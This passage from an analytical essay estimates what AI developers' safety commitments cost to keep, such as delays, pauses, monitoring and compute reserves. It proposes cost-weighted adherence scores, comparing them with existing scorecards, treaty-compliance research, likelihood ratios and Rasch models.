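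The one-month delay has two parts. The first is the profit lost during the delay, which is launch revenue times the share of a month lost times the gross margin. With ranges of $200m to $570m, 0.39 to 0.92, and 30% to 65%, and treating the three as independent, the loss is $41m to $195m. The second part is customers who don't come back. The low figure assumes there are none. The high figure assumes that rivals take half a percentage point of the market, which costs $0.66bn if half of those customers return within a year and the market grows by 50% a year:

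$0.195bn + $0.66bn = $0.86bn

That is 5.7% of quarterly revenue, compared with 0.3% for the low figure.

The other delay rows use the same method, with up to half a percentage point of market share lost for each month of delay. The pause costs as much as the one-month delay plus the cost of idle hardware, which ranges from 15% of 0.2 gigawatts to a whole gigawatt. The developer is assumed to rent replacement compute later to keep its other projects on schedule. Monitoring uses between 0.5% and 6% of all compute. The barred customers would have brought in between 1% and 7% of revenue, at a 60% margin.

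The compute reserve costs its contract price if the developer can rent replacement compute at that price, and 2.5 times as much if it has to turn away customers who pay the average rate. In the last row, sales fall steadily to zero over two years as the developer's models fall behind. The low figure is the gross profit lost in the first year, and the high figure is the total lost over both years.

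### Which parts of the order hold up

The table has two clear gaps. The highest figure for disclosure or testing is $6m, while the lowest figure for anything further down is $41m. Withholding every powerful model costs at least $9bn, and nothing else costs more than $5bn. Closing the first gap would require large errors in several inputs at once. The second gap is proportionally narrower and depends more on guesswork.

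Most of the eight commitments in between could change places. If rivals also waited, a one-month delay would cost at most $195m, and probably much less. The compute reserve would use the same number of chips whatever rivals did. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company even if no rival did, but would accept the rest of its proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. That fits the table, where outside scrutiny is cheap whatever rivals do, while the cost of slowing down depends on whether they slow down too.

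A glut of chips would reverse part of the order. The 5% reserve would cost little more than electricity, at most about $130m a year, and monitoring would become cheap for the same reason. Delays would cost more, because the freed chips would sit idle. Better engineering could also move monitoring toward the cheap end of the ranking. If its overhead fell to 1%, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring even 30% of all compute would cost about $110m a year.

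The order of two commitments can be clear even when their cost ranges overlap. Delaying a model by three months will almost certainly cost more than delaying it by one month, because both costs depend on the same launch revenue and margin. If one cost is at the bottom of its range, the other probably is too.

When the cost estimates for two commitments don't share inputs, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order depends on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose each commitment's high figure is ten times its low figure, and the estimator is 90% confident in both ranges. If one middle estimate is twice the other, there is a 24% chance that the commitment ranked as cheaper costs more. If one is ten times the other, the chance is 1%. These percentages assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An exact ranking from 1 to 12 would therefore contain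 several mistakes, while cost bands that each span a factor of ten would contain few serious ones. The choice between the two formats matters if anyone uses the ranking to decide how heavily to weigh each broken commitment.

The bands below use each commitment's middle value, which is the square root of its low figure times its high figure.

| Middle value as a share of quarterly revenue | Commitments |
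| --- | --- |
| Below 0.01% | Publish a framework |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | Publish system cards; give outside testers two weeks |
| 0.1% to 1% | None |
| 1% to 10% | Secure weights; delay by one or three months; pause the largest run; monitor; bar customers; withhold one flagship |
| 10% to 100% | Reserve 5% of compute |
| Above 100% | Withhold every model above a threshold |

A small correction can move a commitment near the edge of one cost band into the next. Weight security and the one-month delay have middle values of just over 1%, so an estimator should treat them as borderline. More, narrower bands would only create more borderline cases.

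The compute reserve is surprisingly costly, ranking above a three-month delay. This is partly because the table includes a full year of the reserve but only one delay. A developer that delayed both of its flagships by three months every year would lose up to $5bn a year, slightly more than the highest figure for the reserve.

### Commitments that change bands

A system card is cheap only if it's ready on launch day. Writing one costs $0.4m to $1.25m, but delaying a flagship model by a week to finish it costs the developer roughly $10m to $45m in profit, even if every customer comes back. The cheapest way to keep the commitment is to start writing early. A developer that starts late has a strong incentive to release the model first and publish the card afterwards. If outside testers ask for a third week, the developer has the same incentive to release the model before they finish.

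A pause pledge also becomes more expensive when a trigger occurs. If there is a 5% chance each year that the developer will have to pause its largest run for a month, the expected cost is $3m to $78m a year, about a twentieth of what the pause would cost if it happened. This lower expected cost may help explain why commitments to stop are about as common as commitments to test in METR's comparison of twelve safety policies. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, nine say when or how often the company will test, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. If developers mostly promised what was cheap to carry out, testing commitments would be much more common than commitments to stop.

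Securing model weights can delay training if the developer starts too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some improvements should be fairly quick, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prepare now so that they can reach Level 5 security within six months of deciding to. If a developer promises to reach Level 5 before training a certain kind of model but hasn't prepared by then, it has to break the promise or postpone the training, possibly for years.

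Preparing early is expensive too. If Level 5 added 10% to the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, it would cost $760m a year over five years. If the isolated network also slowed research by 5%, the developer would fall another 18 days behind each year, which could cost a further $0.5bn. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests that companies may not reach it on their own.

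The order can also change with the size of the company, because writing a framework costs a small developer about as much as it costs a large one. The Future Society found that the compliance cost rose only from €0.8m to €1.4m between the smallest and largest models it considered, while the total investment in a model rose about 33-fold. Compliance therefore fell from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%.

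Suppose a developer earns $15m a quarter and releases one model a year. A framework, a system card and one outside test would cost it $0.8m to $4.2m, or 5% to 28% of a quarter's revenue. A one-month delay would still cost 0.3% to 6% if its sales followed the same pattern as the large developer's. For this company, the test could easily cost more than the delay.

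## Adherence scores that weight breaches by cost

A cost-weighted adherence score measures how far a developer keeps its commitments, giving more weight to the costlier ones. Without the weighting, a developer that publishes ten system cards on time and breaks one pause pledge would score 91%, even though breaking the pledge may have saved it dozens of times what the ten cards cost. None of the main public scorecards of AI developers weights commitments by cost.

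### What existing scorecards count

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and checks each against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

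All 30 indicators count equally. Public reporting has seven of them, so it makes up 23% of the score, while securing model weights has three and makes up 10%. Securing weights probably costs far more than public reporting, but the number of indicators for each commitment depends only on how the White House worded it.

A company also scores zero on an indicator if it has published nothing about it. This matters most for weight security, because companies can have good security reasons for saying little. In that area, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. The wording also made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 results.

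At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The first promise is cheap, but the second could be extremely expensive. For the developer in the cost ranking, a framework costs at most $1.4m, and withholding every model above a threshold costs at least $9bn.

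Trackers of the Seoul commitments have mostly scored the cheap promise to publish a safety framework, because it had a deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks but does not grade them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

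*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The criteria are weighted by importance for managing risk rather than by commercial cost. The scores also cover only what the frameworks promise, so a company that promised a lot could score well even if it did little of it.

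AI Lab Watch, a site that Zach Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining in September 2025, similarly weighted companies' actions by their current importance for safety. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman says he doesn't feel "great about the numbers" and regards the site mainly as a collection of information. The scores depend heavily on what the scorer counts. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues, who looked only at frameworks, put Meta slightly ahead.

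The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these scorecards. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The overall grade is a plain average of the six domain grades, but each expert decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators in its domain, so if the experts weighted them equally, it would make up less than 2% of a company's overall grade.

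The experts did consider some very costly decisions. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade, a B−. The index also records that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over its limits on military use. The experts had no common unit, such as dollars, for comparing the contract Anthropic gave up with the pledge it dropped.

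### The formula and an example

Let *kᵢ* be how far a developer kept commitment *i*, from 0 (broken) to 1 (kept in full), and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that commitment. The score is

S = Σwᵢkᵢ / Σwᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the commitments. The White House score is the case in which every weight is 1 and every *k* is either 0 or 1. In a cost-weighted score, each weight is what the commitment cost to keep.

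Suppose firms A and B have made the same ten promises. Nine cost $1m each to keep and one costs $100m. A keeps the nine cheap ones and breaks the costly one. B keeps the costly one and four of the others.

| Weights | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 90% | 50% |
| log₁₀(1 + cost in $m) | 57% | 68% |
| Cost | 8% | 95% |

With cost weights, A scores 9/109 and B scores 104/109. B breaks five cheap promises that A keeps, so B ranks first as long as the costly promise costs more than those five combined, which is $5m. The ranking would therefore survive a large error in the $100m estimate, but the scores are less stable. If the true cost were $30m, A would score 23% instead of 8%.

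Taking the logarithm of cost is a compromise that keeps one very costly commitment from dominating the score. The costly commitment gets 6.7 times the weight of a cheap one, instead of 100 times. But the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If costs are measured in thousands of dollars, the ratio falls to 1.7 and A scores higher, 84% to 53%.

The formula should use the net cost when the promise fell due, because that was the developer's incentive to break it. If the net cost is zero or negative, the weight should be zero. The promise that the Seoul trackers mostly check might therefore have zero weight where the law already requires a safety framework, as in California.

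A scorer also has to decide what *k* measures when a developer partly keeps a promise. I think it should measure what the developer delivered, because the weight already covers what the promise cost. If a developer publishes a system card three weeks late, *k* would then be well below 1, even though the developer did nearly all of the work, because its customers had no card while they were deciding how to use the model.

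Reweighting the White House scores shows how much the choice of weights can matter for real companies. Suppose each of the three weight-security indicators costs $100m and each of the other 27 costs $1m. These costs are invented, but a total of $300m for security is within the range used in the cost ranking. Wang and colleagues report enough detail to work out that, of the top six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two security indicators, Google and Amazon each satisfied one, and Meta satisfied none.

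| Company | Published score | Score with invented cost weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 68% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 68% |
| Google | 77% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 36% |
| Meta | 67% | 6% |

Amazon and Meta tie in the published scores but are far apart in the last column. Meta scored zero on weight security because the researchers found no public evidence of it, so the gap doesn't show that Meta breaks its expensive promises. Meta also had less to protect, since it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. Weighting by cost makes missing evidence lower a score more when, as here, companies disclose least about the most expensive commitment.

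### The case for weighting by cost

The title of an engineer's Tech Trenches essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, makes the case for cost weights. If developers keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones, a high percentage of kept promises does little to predict whether they will keep the next expensive one.

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. One group found that governments usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that governments comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

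They compare this to a school official who decides that rehearsals are useless because local orchestras whose rehearsals were cut make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in a district that made no cuts. The official overlooks that an orchestra with less time to rehearse will choose easier music. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and AI developers write most of their own safety policies, so both can similarly choose commitments that are easy to keep.

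Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept treaties are shallow. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions that the Montreal Protocol required came before governments had ratified it.

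Deeper treaties also need stronger penalties. In one of the paper's examples, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts each tariff by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Most safety commitments carry no legal penalty, so a developer that keeps the shallow ones may still break a deep one.

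Ambitious agreements can also produce worse records. According to scholars whom Downs and colleagues cite, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was both the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. A scorer who only counted breaches would rank it below a treaty that required nothing. One exception is the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which was deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that it was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union was about to collapse.

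Cost weights only partly solve the problem of shallow promises. A developer that makes a single $1m promise and keeps it scores 100% whatever the weights. The scorer should therefore also publish the total cost of the promises kept, Σwᵢkᵢ, which is $9m for firm A and $104m for firm B.

Research on signalling gives another reason to pay attention to cost. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examine how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. They recommend costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender pays a price for if it doesn't follow through. They describe four kinds:

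- Tying hands: making a public commitment, so that backing down damages the sender's reputation.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building facilities for testing models.
- Instalment costs: accepting a price that falls due later, such as continuing inspections. They put Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude in this group.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may later earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

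The cost-weighted score treats tying hands differently from the other three. If breaking a pledge would badly damage the developer's reputation, the pledge is a credible signal, but the developer is also less tempted to break it. The net cost of keeping the pledge is therefore low, so it gets little weight. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure restraint, since the developer would have kept the pledge out of self-interest.

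CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that some signals are unintentional. If a developer holds back a model for lack of spare chips, a scorer who doesn't know about the shortage will overestimate the cost and give the developer too much credit.

### What a cheap breach reveals

The main objection to cost weights is that a developer has no commercial excuse for breaking a cheap promise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had said it would share evaluation results. Writing the card would have cost xAI very little. A breach like this suggests that a company has forgotten its promises or doesn't take them seriously, but it would hardly affect a cost-weighted score.

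Likelihood ratios show how much each kind of breach should count. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an event if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose developers are either careful or careless and behave as follows. The probabilities are invented.

| Event | Careful | Careless | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a $1m promise | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
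| Breaks a $1m promise | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Keeps a $100m promise | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Breaks a $100m promise | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the developer is careful, and a ratio below 1 that it is careless. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two types are equally likely. If the developer keeps a cheap promise, the probability that it is careful rises only to 55%, because careless developers usually keep cheap promises too. If it breaks a cheap promise, the probability falls to 9%. Keeping the $100m promise raises the probability to 86%, while breaking that promise lowers it less, to 31%.

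So kept and broken promises need different weights. Kept promises are more informative when they were expensive to keep, but on these numbers, broken promises are more informative when keeping them would have cost little.

The full records of firms A and B then look very different from their cost-weighted scores. Multiplying the ratios for A's ten promises gives 2.8, so the probability that A is careful is 73%. B kept the $100m promise and scored 95%, but it broke five cheap promises, so the probability that it is careful is about one in 7,000.

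That verdict on B is too harsh if its five breaches of cheap promises had a single cause, such as one understaffed publications team. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each breach is separate evidence. If the scorer instead treats all nine cheap promises as one observation, which A passed and B failed, the probability of being careful is 35% for A and 38% for B. The right probabilities are probably somewhere between the results of these two treatments, and a scorer would have to find out why each promise was broken to know where.

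If every developer has made the same promises, the scorer can combine the two ratios for each promise into one weight, the logarithm of the kept ratio minus the logarithm of the broken ratio. This is 1.09 for a $1m promise and 1.13 for the $100m one. On these numbers, the $100m promise should get only 4% more weight than a $1m promise, not 100 times as much, so the plain percentage is close to the best available score.

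This result depends on the invented probabilities. If careful developers kept 99% of cheap promises and careless ones 95%, the costly promise should get about 1.6 times the weight of a cheap one. Only very unusual probabilities would justify a ratio of 100.

The shortcut fails when developers have promised different things. Suppose one developer made only the nine cheap promises, another made all ten, and both kept every promise they made. The formula for S gives both a score of 100%, whatever the weights. Likelihood ratios give the first an 86% probability of being careful and the second a 97% probability.

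The cost-weighted score measures how much of the cost of its promises a developer was willing to bear, while likelihood ratios help predict what the developer will do next. It is difficult to replace the invented probabilities in those ratios with real ones because very few expensive promises have ever come due.

### Weighting by potential harm

A scorer could instead weight each promise by the harm that breaking it might cause. Suppose a promise to test one model costs $1m to keep, and breaking it creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1tn of damage, which is an expected harm of $100m. A promise to delay a second model costs $500m to keep, and breaking it causes $50m of expected harm. One developer skips the test but delays the second model, while another runs the test but releases the second model early.

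| | Weighted by cost | Weighted by harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the test, delays the model | 99.8% | 33% |
| Does the test, releases early | 0.2% | 67% |

Weighting breaches by harm suits a regulator deciding which ones to investigate first. The weights are less useful for judging a developer's character, because a developer can commit a dangerous breach by oversight, or spend heavily to keep a promise that would have been harmless to break.

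Harm is also much harder to estimate than cost. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in a million, the expected harm from skipping the test would be $1m instead of $100m, and the second developer's score would drop from 67% to 2%. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Stelling and colleagues avoid the problem by using their judgment to weight the criteria. That is probably sensible, but readers who would weight the criteria differently will not accept the score.

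### Inferring difficulty from who complies

Exam boards often have to compare students who answered different questions. They can use item-response models, which estimate how hard each question is from the students who got it right. The same method could estimate how hard a promise is to keep without any cost figures. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a developer keeps a promise is

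P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the developer's reliability and *b* is the difficulty of the promise. A typical developer has a θ of 0, so it keeps a promise with a difficulty of 0 half the time.

Suppose two developers each keep six of ten promises. A typical developer would keep the first developer's promises half the time and the second's 90% of the time. The model gives the first developer a θ of 0.4 and the second a θ of −1.8. If both then made promises like the first developer's, the first would keep about 60% of them and the second about 14%.

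When all developers face the same promises, the Rasch model ranks them by how many they kept, regardless of how hard each promise was to keep. Applying it to the White House data would therefore not change the companies' order, and would put firm A ahead of firm B. More complex models give extra weight to promises that separate reliable developers from unreliable ones, but these promises are not necessarily the hardest or most expensive to keep.

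Using the method on so few companies also creates practical problems. All 16 companies satisfied the White House indicator on reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and none satisfied the one on helping citizens understand the technology. The method can't estimate how difficult either indicator is, because any sufficiently low difficulty fits the first result equally well, and any sufficiently high difficulty fits the second.

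Low compliance doesn't always mean high cost. On average, companies satisfied only 34% of the indicators on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight satisfied none. A reward programme should cost far less than protecting model weights, and companies have a reason to advertise one. The low score may reflect carelessness or the scorers' standards more than expense.

Finally, developers choose their own promises. If only companies with excellent security teams promise excellent security, most of them will keep the promise and the model will rate it as easy to keep. The orchestra example has the same problem, and the method can't correct for it without data on developers that avoided the promise.

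### Promises that never fell due

Suppose a developer has kept three of nine promises that cost $1m each to keep, and has also pledged to pause under conditions that haven't yet occurred, which would cost $100m. The developer scores 94% (103/109) if the scorer counts the pledge as kept, but 33% (3/9) if the scorer leaves it out.

In the White House study, companies satisfied 92% of the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images, more than for any other commitment, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that those companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously". A company with 11 of the 30 points scores 37%. If four of its points came from labelling content it doesn't produce, leaving those indicators out would reduce its score to 7/26, or 27%.

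Pledges that have not been triggered, such as the pause pledge, would be better left out of the score and listed next to it, with their estimated cost when due and who decides whether a trigger has occurred. A scorer could instead give the pause pledge partial credit by weighting it at its expected cost. With a 5% chance of a trigger, the weight would be $5m and the developer would score 8/14, or 57%, but this would reward the developer for a decision it never had to make.

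Long deadlines cause a similar problem. OpenAI's four-year compute pledge doesn't expire until July 2027, so a strict scorer couldn't yet record it as broken, although the team it was meant for no longer exists. A scorer could compare the compute delivered so far with a steady schedule, unless the developer had said it would deliver most of it at the end.

### Promises withdrawn early

Withdrawing a promise can improve a developer's score. Suppose firm A's $100m promise is about to fall due. Firm A scores 8% if it breaks the promise, but 9/9, or 100%, if it withdraws the promise the day before and the scorer removes it from the list.

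Counting every withdrawal as a breach would be too strict, because circumstances change and some policies openly allow revision, as Anthropic's did when it dropped its pause pledge. One solution is to count a withdrawn promise as broken but weight it by the expected cost the developer avoided. If there was a 20% chance that the $100m promise would have fallen due in the following year, the weight is $20m and A scores 9/29, or 31%. If the chance was 1%, A scores 90%. A developer's score then falls only a little if it withdraws a promise long before it matters, but almost as much as for a breach if it waits until a trigger is near.

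To do this, the scorer has to keep dated copies of every policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish a reasonable update from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes. They describe one suspicious sequence at xAI. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Since the framework was still a draft when xAI released the model, the scorer would also need a rule on whether drafts count as promises.

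### Gaming the weights

Developers would try to raise any score that customers or regulators took seriously. The easiest way to do this is to make many trivial promises if the score weights promises equally, or one expensive-looking promise that costs nothing if it weights them by cost. For example, a developer that needs six more weeks to finish a model could announce that it is delaying the model for safety. If the scorer values the delay at $100m, the developer could break its nine other promises, valued at $1m each, and still score 92%.

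Logarithmic weights create another loophole. A $100m promise has a weight of 2.0, but ten promises of $10m each have a combined weight of 10.4. A developer could make its safest promises count about five times as much by splitting them up. Splitting makes no difference with plain cost weights, because the parts add up to the same total.

Vague wording is a problem for every method, since a developer that says it "may consider" pausing has made no commitment it could break. Stelling and colleagues give such language lower marks than a firm commitment. Someone scoring adherence could do something similar by leaving vague promises out when adding up the cost of the commitments a developer kept.

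Outsiders should set the weights before anyone knows which promises the developer will break. Otherwise the developer has a reason to exaggerate the cost of promises it kept and play down the cost of those it broke. The outsiders would still depend on the developer for most of the figures, including its original release schedule.

Publishing the record by cost band, instead of as a single number, would remove much of the reward for gaming. For each band, a table could show how many promises the developer kept, broke, withdrew and never had to act on. Firm A's table would have nine kept promises in the $1m band and one broken promise in the $100m band. Firm B's would have four kept and five broken in the $1m band, and one kept in the $100m band. Readers worried about carelessness could look at breaches in the lower band, and those worried about a future pause could look at breaches in the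 higher one, without accepting anyone else's weights.
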